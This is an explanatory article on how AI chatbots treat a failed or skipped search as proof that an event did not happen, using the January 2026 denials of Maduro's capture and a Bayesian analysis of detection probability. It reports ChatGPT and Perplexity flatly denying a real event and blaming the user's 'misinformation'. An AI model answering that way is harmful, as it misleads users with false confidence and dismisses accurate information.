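# Absence of evidence when AI search and training data lag behind events

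## Why can an AI system fail to find an event that happened?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learns from text collected up to some date. It relies on a search tool for anything later, but search results also lag behind events, sometimes by minutes and sometimes by hours or more. So when a chatbot finds nothing about an event that a user asks about, either the event did not happen or news of it has not reached the system. Whether this absence of evidence suggests that the event did not happen depends on how likely the search was to find something if it had.

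In the early hours of 3 January 2026, US forces struck targets in northern Venezuela and captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced the capture at 4:21 am Eastern time. A little before 9 am, the magazine WIRED asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Perplexity, a search service that advertises "real-time answers to any question".

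Two of the four chatbots, ChatGPT and Perplexity, got it badly wrong. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes their replies from WIRED's article. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", denied both the invasion and the capture, and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake, according to *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom WIRED had asked for an explanation. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, the problem was gone, and that afternoon a Slashdot reader got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

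In the hour after President Biden withdrew from the 2024 election, almost all popular chatbots either denied that he had or declined to answer, according to the Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots*. The services had web search when they failed in the same way in 2026, so people disagreed about the cause.

WIRED called the denials "expected behavior". Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing, and the version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024. Marcus similarly said that a pure language model is stuck at the time of its training, and that companies attach everything else to it with varying reliability. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its researchers put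 the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January and got a correct answer from a web search. OpenAI had almost certainly not retrained the model in two days. The researchers argued that if the cutoff were the real constraint, the answers would be out of date every time. They blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search, and they called the failure a "product defect" because the companies advertise live search as the remedy for old training data.

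The retest shows that the cutoff cannot be the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the model failed because it did not search. By 5 January the story had led the news for two days, and OpenAI may have patched the problem, as Marcus supposed. A search at 9 am on 3 January might have returned nothing useful, although Claude and Gemini did not get the story wrong at that hour, which suggests that at least some search tools could find good reports. Perplexity's account also points to a fault that occurred before any search results were returned. A spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the question had triggered a "likely fraud" flag. CJR takes this to mean that the system then used less computing on the question and may have answered from stale data. But a model that searched and read only pages from December could also have written "as of late 2025".

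The Tow Center has the better argument about responsibility. To follow WIRED's advice to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past, users would have to allow for a routing decision that they can't see or control.

### Training and retrieval

A language model gets its knowledge in two ways. The first is training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. What the model learns is spread across those numbers, which stop changing when training ends. A model whose training data ends in September 2024 has no record of events in January 2026, just as an encyclopedia printed in 2024 would have none.

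How a model responds to a question about events after its cutoff depends largely on how its makers trained it to handle uncertainty. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that locates the point where a model's knowledge ends, found that the rate at which models refused to answer questions beyond that point ranged from 13% for Google's small Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT lacked the news about Maduro, but not why it answered "That didn't happen" instead of "I have no information about this".

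The second way is retrieval, in which a program fetches documents, usually by web search, and adds them to the model's input. The model then answers from these documents as well as from its training. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without the retrieved information unless the system saves it separately.

An AI search tool usually consults a search index, a stored copy of web pages that a program called a crawler has collected beforehand. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a setting that either lets the tool fetch live pages or restricts it to stored ones. Live access is the default, but the tool usually still needs an index to find a page before it can open it. The retrieval lag is the time between an event and when a system's search can return a report of it. This lag can vary a lot even within one product. When a journalist tested an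 early version of ChatGPT's browsing for the Reuters Institute's *ChatGPT is now online*, details of one British news story took two and a half hours to appear after the BBC's first alert, while another story appeared within five minutes.

### From event to answer

Between the raid in Caracas and a correct answer on someone's screen lay a chain of steps:

1. The event happens.
2. Someone reports it.
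3. A search index takes in the report.
4. The system runs a search.
5. The search returns the report.
6. The model reads it.
7. The model believes it, in the sense that its answer treats the report as true.

The model does not control the early steps, such as publication and indexing. Explosions began in Venezuela at about 1 am Eastern time, more than three hours before Trump announced the capture. At 3 am, even the best search tool could have found reports of explosions but no official confirmation of a capture. Indexing depends partly on publishers. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a website becomes eligible for ChatGPT's search results by allowing the company's crawler, but OpenAI does not guarantee it a place. OpenAI also warns there that results can be incomplete or outdated.

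The Tow Center blamed the fourth step, which has now been measured. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs as far as they could establish. They let each model decide whether to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least nine questions in ten. They searched 98–99% of the time when the question contained a time cue such as "2025" or "latest", and 77–82% of the time when it did not. WIRED's question, at least as Slashdot renders it, had no such cue. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the questions. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39, so its search tool worked well enough. On 90 of the 152 questions where it did not search, it chose "not enough information". The comparison between models is not clean, because Mistral's instructions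 discouraged needless searching and GPT-5 mini, through a bug, never received them. The bug cannot account for the effect of time cues, which appears within each of the three models, but Pathirage and Srijomkwan looked for that effect only after the fact and with a crude list of words.

Larger and newer models also skip searches. For *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training cutoffs, such as who currently runs a given company. The models failed to search on 6% to 12.5% of the questions and got all of those wrong.

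Searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. None of the four models scored above 72% overall. Kale had two people sort a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search. In roughly 40–47% of them, the model had written a poor query, for example by leaving out an essential name. In another 40–53%, the query was sound but the search returned outdated or inadequate pages. In only 7–16%, the search returned the right information but the answer didn't reflect it. (The shares for GPT-5 add up to more than 100%, so these are approximate.) Kale also tried a simpler setup, in which a script ran a Google search, had the same model summarise the top two results, and gave it the summary. Accuracy rose from 61–71% to 85–91%. So for many of the failures, an ordinary search could find a report of the change that the model's own search had missed.

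At the last step, a model can still misjudge a claim despite having adequate evidence or a fair test of it. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes two such faults in models that classify news clips as real or fake. A model that judged videos by their content alone was too likely to reject unusual but genuine events. In one case it labelled a real video fake partly because it concluded that 29 February 2024 did not exist, though 2024 was a leap year. A second model, which could search for outside evidence, treated finding none as proof that none existed.

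Users have difficulty telling these failures apart. A skipped search, a search of an out-of-date index and a model's disbelief in a sound article can all produce the reply "there is no credible reporting of this". Even researchers with access to the underlying system struggle to identify the cause. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to search on 124 questions but declined to answer 79 of them. In 31 of those refusals, the stated reason was that the date was in the future or fictional. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that the search results never reached the step that wrote the final answer, perhaps because of a limit on output length, though the stated reason suggests disbelief. They could not establish whether Gemini 2.5 Flash had searched at all, because their indicator was stuck on "yes". Developers who build on OpenAI's tool can narrow down the cause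 by listing each search and every page it consulted, while someone reading a chatbot's reply has only the citations, if there are any.

### Weighing an empty result

In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change a belief. It is the probability of the observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Multiplying the odds before the observation (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it (the posterior odds). Suppose a neighbour is as likely to be at home as out, which is odds of 1 to 1, and her windows are dark one evening. If she leaves the lights off on one evening in five when she is in, and always when she is out, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 1, or 0.2. The odds that she is at home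 fall to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. At noon her windows would be dark whether or not she was at home, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

A search that never ran provides no evidence about whether an event happened. If ChatGPT did not search on the morning of 3 January, it would have had no reports in front of it whether or not the president had been captured, so the lack of reports had a likelihood ratio of 1. That left only the prior probability that a sitting president would be captured overnight. This probability is low, which made some doubt reasonable, but the system had made no observation that could support a flat denial.

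A system with incomplete evidence about an event can make two mistakes. False denial is telling a user that a real event did not happen, as ChatGPT and Perplexity did. False acceptance is affirming an event that did not happen. With the same evidence, reducing one error tends to increase the other. A system that requires strong confirmation will reject more hoaxes, but also more true reports in the hours when only a few outlets have them. A lower threshold accepts more of both. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but more searching does not always supply it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) warns that noisy or irrelevant results can make a model less able to abstain when it should.

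Abstaining from an answer avoids both errors but makes a chatbot less useful. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, according to which chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later.

A chatbot that had learned to accept whatever the newest posts showed would have been right that Maduro was captured, but it would also have accepted fake photographs of the capture. Soon after Trump's announcement, photographs spread online that appeared to show Maduro under armed guard at an airfield. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* rated them false, after a watermark detector showed that some had come from Google's AI tools. Chiara Vercellone, a senior analyst at NewsGuard, told AFP in a report on RNZ (2026) that such fakes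 are harder to expose because they "often approximate reality".

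## When does finding nothing count against a claim?

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false when someone has actually searched. If the motto were strictly true, a chatbot that searched for news of a coup and found none would have learned nothing about whether the coup had happened. Stephens examines two uses of the motto. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, invoked it in 2002 when commenting on the failure of UN inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who conclude that there is no intelligent life on other planets because nobody has found any.

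The proof takes a few lines. Let C be the claim and R the event that a search finds a report of it. P(C | R) is the probability of the claim after the search finds a report, and P(C | no R) is its probability after the search finds nothing. Before the search, nobody knows which of the two will apply, so the probability of the claim is their average, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(C) = P(R) × P(C | R) + P(no R) × P(C | no R)

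If finding a report would raise the probability of a claim, finding none must lower it, because the probability before the search is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. Suppose a claim is 50% likely, and a search has a 40% chance of finding a report that would make it 95% likely. If the search finds nothing, the probability must fall to 20%, because 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the name "risk principle" for the rule that if one result of an experiment would support a hypothesis, the opposite result must count against it.

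Stephens illustrates the argument's assumptions with a woman in a cabin in the snow. If she sees no bear tracks outside, that is evidence that no bear has visited, provided she wasn't already certain about the bear, tracks are more likely with a bear than without one, and she has taken account of everything else she knows. If she is staying with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks, the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came, so the lack of tracks isn't evidence. She also has to look, since she would see no tracks from bed either way. AI search can fail in both ways, because a news site may block the crawler, as the friend hides the tracks, or the AI may not search at all.

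### How much an empty search should change

The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality whose version of the proof Econlib quotes, adds that missing evidence can count strongly or very weakly against a claim, depending on how likely the evidence was to appear. For instance, fossils rarely form, so a gap in the fossil record is weak evidence.

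How strongly an empty search counts against a claim depends mostly on the detection probability d, the chance that the search would have found a report if the event had happened. Let f be the chance of finding a report even though the event did not happen, because of a hoax or a mistaken article. The likelihood ratio of an empty search is then (1 − d) / (1 − f), which is close to 1 − d when false reports are rare.

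Suppose a user claims that the king of Spain abdicated three days ago. News organisations around the world would have covered it, so d might be 99%, and f might be 1%. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.01. If the claim started at even odds, an empty search reduces its probability from 50% to about 1%. Downey does a similar calculation for unicorns in *Absence of Evidence*. People have explored most of the world's land, so Downey puts the chance that they would have found unicorns, if there were any, at 99%. Finding none is therefore 100 times more likely if unicorns don't exist than if they do.

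Now suppose the user claims that a councillor in a small Welsh town resigned twenty minutes ago. Perhaps d is 5% and f is 0.1%. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.999, or about 0.95, and the probability falls from 50% to 48.7%. The empty search is still evidence against the claim, but it is too weak to justify changing an answer. As d approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1 and the effect disappears. This is true even when finding a report would settle the matter. If d is 2% and a report is a thousand times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, finding one multiplies the odds by 1,000, while finding none multiplies them by 0.98.

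The table shows the probability of a claim after an empty search, for three starting probabilities, if false reports never occur.

| Detection probability | Claim starts at 10% | Claim starts at 50% | Claim starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% | 81.8% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

If a claim was 90% likely beforehand, and a search that would catch nine real events in ten finds nothing, the claim is still close to even. A flat "no" is justified only if the search had a very high chance of finding the event or the claim was already doubtful.

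Detection probabilities are also easy to overestimate, because several steps must all succeed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone has reported an event, an 80% chance that the search index includes the report, and an 80% chance that the search then returns it. Each step looks fairly reliable, but the combined probability of detection is only 58%. An empty search would lower the probability of a claim from 50% to about 30%, but would not refute it.

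False reports also make an empty result weaker evidence against a claim. Rumours that a celebrity has died often circulate while the celebrity is alive. If a system counts any social media post as a report, the chance of finding one might be 90% when the celebrity has died (d) and 60% when they haven't (f), so the ratio (1 − d) / (1 − f) is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. Without the false rumours, it would be 0.1.

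### The best case for the motto

Some people who repeat the motto may only mean that missing evidence isn't proof. Cook (2011) notes that the motto would be correct if it said "proof" instead of "evidence". Cook contrasts the dodo with the coelacanth, a fish known from fossils. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is overwhelming evidence that dodos are extinct. Scientists believed for the same kind of reason that the coelacanth had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. People were more likely to find a surviving dodo than a surviving coelacanth, which helps explain why the inference about dodos was safer. The dodo was a large flightless bird on an island that people had settled, while coelacanths live in deep water where few people fish.

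Statisticians have a better reason to like the motto. A drug trial that finds no side effects may have been too small to find any, and Stephens warns against treating the result of a badly designed study as negative evidence. Statisticians call the chance that a study detects a real effect its "power", which is the same as detection probability. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in a 2009 article that Strevens discusses, accordingly read the motto as an exaggerated way of saying that in many interesting cases absence of evidence is only very weak evidence of absence.

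Strevens finds this reading odd, since it has statisticians wearing T-shirts with a slogan they know is false. He offers a stronger defence, in which the motto means that missing evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. His example, adapted from Sober, is an expedition that looks for a fossil of a form intermediate between two species. If it finds one, everybody agrees that the form existed, even if they disagree about how likely the discovery was, because the find would have been impossible otherwise. If it finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the expedition was to find a fossil if the form did exist. That depends on how the animal lived, whether its remains fossilised and whether the fossils ended up where the expedition dug, and scientists can reasonably disagree about all of these. They will agree that the empty dig counts against the form's existence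 to some degree, but not on whether the form probably never existed or the expedition didn't look hard enough.

When a search system finds no article about a resignation, how much that counts against the claim depends on how likely the index was to contain one if the resignation had happened. The system may have no good estimate of that likelihood, which matters only when it hasn't found a reliable article.

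Strevens doesn't fully endorse this defence. It implies that fruitless searching is never scientific evidence against something's existence unless the search has covered every possible place, which he calls "a rather extreme doctrine". Web search also allows a practical reply, because people can measure how likely it is to detect an event. A researcher can take a hundred events that certainly happened, search for each one an hour later, and count how many searches succeed, whereas nobody can rerun the formation of fossils. The count gives different observers a common figure to work from, at least for events of the same kind.

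Even without measurements, disagreement about the detection probability matters less when the estimates are all very low or all very high. People who put it at 1% and 5% both think the empty search was nearly worthless. People who put it at 90% and 99% disagree about the search's strength by a factor of ten, but both think it cut the odds at least tenfold. The uncertainty matters most when the plausible values run from, say, 5% to 95%, because a claim that started at 50% could then end up anywhere between 49% and 5%. The range is probably often this wide for important events in their first hour, so an empty search then doesn't settle much.

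Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, makes a different objection. Scientists who study the distant past routinely appeal to missing evidence even when they had no strong expectation of finding any. Brewer thinks these appeals are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect the main hypothesis to the evidence. This is compatible with the Bayesian result, which allows a weak expectation to yield weak evidence. But it suggests that an empty search too weak to settle a claim can still be a reason to check whether the index is current. A system that finds nothing about a claimed earthquake can search for another event from the same hour that it has good reason to think happened. If that event is missing too, the index is probably behind and the first empty result means little.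 If it appears, the search was more likely to have found a real earthquake, so finding nothing counts more strongly against the claim.

### When would someone have heard?

People often make this judgement about news. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard by now if it were true. Goldberg thinks this kind of reasoning is often sound. A fan who worries that a team will trade its star player can reasonably take the lack of news to mean that it hasn't happened yet, because sports reporters compete to break such stories. But the friend was wrong to expect that he would have heard about the fall in poverty, which had attracted relatively little coverage.

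In *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011), Goldberg argues that hearing nothing counts against a claim only if someone regularly reports events of that kind, enough time has passed for a report to come out, and the report can reach the person drawing the conclusion. Any of these conditions can fail for an AI system. The town's local newspapers may have closed. The event may be ten minutes old, and the probability of detecting it grows with time. Or the only report may be behind a paywall or in a language that the system didn't search.

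Historians face the same problem with old texts and call the inference an argument from silence. They generally ask whether the writer was in a position to know about the event and would have thought it worth mentioning, and whether the relevant writings have survived. Most of the Great Wall that visitors see today dates from the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368, more than seventy years after Marco Polo went home. The wall's absence from his book is therefore a weak reason to doubt that he reached China, though it is among the reasons sceptics have given.

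The motives of people who stay silent also matter. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023), 325 people in Britain read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the government's tax reforms. When the politician had a reason to say yes and said nothing, readers became more confident that the true answer was no. The effect was larger when the politician was the finance minister than when it was a junior member with no role in finance, who might not have known the answer. It was also larger when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street.

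Whether official silence counts against an event depends on what the government would say if the event had happened and what it would say if it hadn't. The US government had strong reasons to announce that it had captured Nicolás Maduro, so a full day without an announcement would have been strong evidence that it hadn't captured him. A government that has lost a submarine may prefer to keep quiet, so its silence would be much weaker evidence that nothing had happened. If a government would normally deny a false rumour at once, its silence may even support the rumour.

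### How people judge missing evidence

Logic textbooks traditionally list the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. An example is the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects has a similar form and can be reasonable. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. The ghost argument is weak because our tests would be bad at detecting ghosts and because we had little reason to believe in ghosts to begin with. The strength of the drug argument depends on the quality of the trials.

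In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) tested whether ordinary people reason this way. In an earlier experiment by Oaksford and Hahn, people found a negative argument more convincing when it rested on 50 studies than when it rested on one. In the 2005 study, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport and rated how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a small but statistically significant difference. The reliability of the source mattered far more. Arguments from good sources averaged 5.58 and those from poor sources 3.21.

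The preference for positive arguments need not be a bias. Hahn and colleagues show that when a claim starts at even odds, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one if the test gives few false alarms but misses real cases more often. Web search is often such a test. Suppose a search finds 70% of real events and returns a false report for 1% of invented ones. If a claim starts at 50%, finding a report makes it 98.6% likely to be true, while finding nothing makes it only about 77% likely to be false.

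A second experiment by Hahn and colleagues dealt with how complete a record is. In their example, the organiser of a staff picnic remarks that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but it shows that he is if everyone has replied, including Smith. In between, confidence should rise with the number of replies. The 72 participants judged arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, newspaper archives and a train timetable. The strength of an inference from missing information varied with the type of record. For the library, people were more willing to conclude that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent (6.16) than that it was absent because the catalogue did not list it as present (4.0), presumably because they had in mind that catalogues mark books that are out on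 loan.

Other studies support this. Anne Hsu and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Improbable Research's *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2016), varied how much people should expect something to be absent. In two experiments, people distinguished coincidences from meaningful absences roughly as a simple Bayesian model predicts. Young and colleagues asked a separate group of 49 people for their starting beliefs about the politicians, then used a Bayesian model to predict from those beliefs how far readers would change their minds. The predictions explained 98% of the variation in average answers across the eight versions of the dialogue.

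On average, participants in these experiments responded to the right factors, but they were told what they needed to know about the source. The experiments don't show that someone reading "no credible reports found" under a chatbot's answer can work out how good the search was.

### "I would remember it"

A person or a language model can also search its own memory and find nothing. In the 1970s, Allan Collins and other researchers at the company Bolt Beranek and Newman studied what they called the lack-of-knowledge inference, in which someone concludes that a statement is false because they would know if it were true. *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (Collins, Warnock and colleagues, 1975) credits the idea to a 1973 paper by Jaime Carbonell and Collins, and gives the example of a person who was asked whether any South American country besides Venezuela had oil. The person replied "Not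 particularly" and added that Venezuela was the only one making money from it. In the paper's reconstruction, the person remembered oil as important for Venezuela, knew less important facts about the other countries, and inferred that any significant oil there would have come to mind too. The answer was wrong, because other countries were also making money from oil, though much less. Collins thought the person hedged because the inference is uncertain at best.

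The researchers built the same inference into SCHOLAR, a computer program that taught geography. When a student asked whether Guyana produced rubber, and SCHOLAR had no information stored about this, it looked at countries listed as rubber producers, such as Peru and Colombia. The more important rubber was to those countries, and the more information SCHOLAR had about Guyana's farming, the more confidently it could answer "no". Collins and colleagues did not want the program to treat everything missing from its database as false, a policy computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. A catalogue of moon rocks might be complete, which would justify answering "no" about a type of rock it didn't list, but a geography database with no US volcanoes in it should lead to "I don't know". Later work in AI built on this research. For example, Konolige's *Circumscriptive Ignorance* (1982) partly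 formalised how a reasoner can establish that it doesn't know something.

Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested when people treat a failure to remember something as evidence that it didn't happen. They had asked one man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure that he hadn't, because "It's not something that one would forget." In the first experiment, 14 students rated how likely it was that a character had experienced something, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). When they learned that the character couldn't remember it, the average rating fell from 1.26 to −0.78. It fell by 3.36 points for memorable experiences, such as seeing an elephant at the zoo, and by 0.71 for less memorable ones, such as seeing a lynx. The average rating after a failure to remember was −1.46 if the character was an expert and −0.10, close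 to neutral, if the character was a novice.

For events before a language model's knowledge cutoff, these two factors are a reasonable guide. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2024 might be told that a US president died in office in 2015. Thousands of documents would have mentioned the death, so the model would almost certainly have some record of it. Finding none is about as strong as evidence from memory can be, and the model can reject the claim without a search. If the claim is instead that a bakery in Lyon closed in 2015, the model would probably know nothing about it whether or not it was true, so its lack of a memory is very weak evidence against the claim.

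The same inference is worthless for events after the cutoff, however important they are. A model with a September 2024 cutoff would have no memory of Maduro's capture whether or not it took place, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. SCHOLAR's rule would still give a confident "no", because the capture of a president is highly memorable news and the model has read a great deal about Venezuela. A model that relied on the rule without checking the date would most confidently deny the major news that users are most likely to ask about.

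Knowing a lot about a subject doesn't solve the problem. Gentner and Collins suspected that people judge their expertise by how many similar things they can remember, so that forgetting one item seems more significant when others come easily to mind. Their second experiment, with another 14 students, did not support this. Failing to remember an item lowered its rated likelihood by 1.32 points when a character remembered two similar items, but by only 0.63 when the character remembered five. They considered several explanations, including that the longer list drew attention away from what the character knew. The number of related facts is also a poor guide for a language model, which can recall hundreds of facts about Venezuelan politics up to 2024, none of which makes it more likely to know what happened in 2026.

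We also have to weigh the absence of a memory against other evidence. Gentner and Collins note that the man who was sure he had never met Nixon would have been more likely to meet him if he had lived in San Clemente, California, when Nixon did. A user's question can give a chatbot similar evidence. People do ask about things that never happened, but they are more likely to ask why the United States has captured a foreign president if it has just done so. For an event after the model's training cutoff, the question may be weak evidence that the event happened, and the model's lack of any memory of it is no evidence against it.

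## How much should the passage of time change the verdict?

Finding nothing ten minutes after an alleged earthquake means little, while finding nothing two days later means a lot. A small model shows how quickly an empty search gains weight. It splits the detection probability d into three parts:

- c is the chance that someone reports a real event of this kind where the search tool can reach it.
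- F(t) is the chance that a published report is in the search index t hours after the event.
- r is the chance that the search returns the indexed report and the model reads it.

Detection requires all three, so d = c × F(t) × r. If we ignore false reports for now, an empty search multiplies the odds of the claim by 1 − d, as the previous section explained.

Suppose a user says that a head of state has died, and the claim's initial probability is 50%. Almost any such death would make the news, so let c be 0.98, and let r be 0.9. (All figures for news searches in this section are illustrative, not measured.) If F is 0.3 after one hour, d is 0.98 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.26. An empty search then multiplies the odds by about 0.74, which lowers the probability to 42%. If F is 0.99 after two days, d is about 0.87, and an empty search at that point lowers the probability from 50% to 11%.

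| Claimed event | Time since the event | c | F(t) | d | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a head of state | 1 hour | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 42% |
| Death of a head of state | 2 days | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 11% |
| Minor local event | 1 hour | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 49% |
| Minor local event | 2 days | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 45% |
| Any event, but no search ran | Any | Any | Any | 0 | 50% |

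Waiting hardly helps with the minor event, because in four cases out of five nobody will ever publish a report that the tool can find. The table probably overstates how well the search performs on such events. The index needs only one of the thousands of articles about a head of state's death, but a councillor's resignation may produce a single article that takes longer to reach the index.

Biologists met the same difficulty on the Pacific island of Rota in 2014, after a trap caught a brown treesnake, an invasive species that has wiped out most of the native forest birds on nearby Guam. Searchers walked 639 km of survey lines at night and found no more snakes. In *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018) estimated that the search had a 99% chance of finding at least one snake if there were 25 per square kilometre,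 but only a 17% chance if there was one per square kilometre.

When a chatbot skips the search, r is zero and the claim remains as likely as it was before. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) applies the same rule to places an object-tracking system had no chance to observe.

AI search agents don't reliably discount uninformative searches in this way. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every page supporting the correct answer from the agents' search results. All the models then did worse than when they answered from memory alone. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since the agents didn't know pages were missing and would normally expect to find support for a true answer. But they often gave up correct answers for wrong ones, which a lack of support alone doesn't justify.

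### Searching again

Ecologists who look for a rare frog and don't find it usually go back and look again. In *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, Wintle, Walshe and colleagues give the example of a species that a single survey has a 50% chance of detecting where it is present. Six surveys in a row would all miss it only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). This calculation assumes that the surveys are independent, so that missing the frog on Monday doesn't make missing it on Tuesday any more likely.

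Repeated web searches usually aren't independent, because they consult the same index. If the index has no report of a death one hour after it happened, it will probably still have none thirty seconds later, however the model words its query. Searching again only improves the chance of retrieving a report that is already indexed, which is r for a single search. In the head-of-state example, if the death is real, the probability that the index holds a report after an hour is 0.98 × 0.3, or 0.294. Two searches would find that report with probability 0.294 × (1 − 0.1²), or about 0.291, compared with 0.265 for one search. A second empty search lowers the probability of the claim only from 42% to 41%.

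A system that treated the two searches as independent would multiply the odds by 0.74 twice and arrive at 35%. The error grows with every search. After ten empty searches in the first hour, this method gives 4%, while the correct figure is still 41%. An agent could become almost certain that a real event hadn't happened by repeating the same search on a stale index.

If the death is real but a search one hour later finds nothing, there is a 96% chance that the index had no report, which searching again can't fix. After two days, that chance is only 23%, and it is more likely that the search missed a report that was there. A second search is then worth running, and if it also finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true falls from 11% to 4%. This assumes that the second search has a fresh chance of finding a report, so the model should reword the query or use a different search engine,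 since repeating the same words may only bring back the same pages.

In the first hour, it is better to wait before reaching a verdict. If searches after one hour and after two days both find nothing, the probability that the claim is true falls to 9%. The later search alone would have lowered it to 11%, so the earlier one adds little.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for these diminishing returns. They model an AI agent that looks through old records for a detail it needs, such as a product specification, without knowing whether the records contain it. Let p be the probability that the detail is there, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

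pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

For the head of state after one hour, the death is 50% likely and the index would hold a report of it with probability 0.294 if it had happened, so p is 0.147. With α at 0.9, the first search has a 13% chance of finding a report. If it finds nothing, the second has a 1.5% chance. Wang and colleagues use the formula to work out when an agent should stop searching and ask a person.

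The search for Air France flight 447 is an example of correlated failures from search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost objects. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon meant to send out sound underwater. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. French investigators later asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck probably lay, given where earlier searches had failed to find it.

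In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014), the analysts report that they gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash and the ships a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. The ships' chance of hearing at least one beacon was therefore 92% if the two survived or failed independently, but only 72% if they survived or failed together. The analysts settled on 77%, giving more weight to the second possibility because the beacons might have been mounted close together. In April 2011, searchers found the wreck in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. One recovered beacon gave no signal even with a full battery, and both had probably failed.

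Stone and colleagues also allowed for faults that they couldn't identify. Aircraft had searched the surface for almost six days before finding any debris, and such a long delay seemed unlikely if the search had worked as expected. The analysts therefore assumed a 70% chance that most of this effort had been useless for some unknown reason. AI search needs a similar allowance. If there is a 20% chance that the search tool is broken without showing an error, an empty search after two days lowers the probability of the death claim to 23% instead of 11%. Repeating the search with the same tool can't lower it below 18%, however many times it is done.

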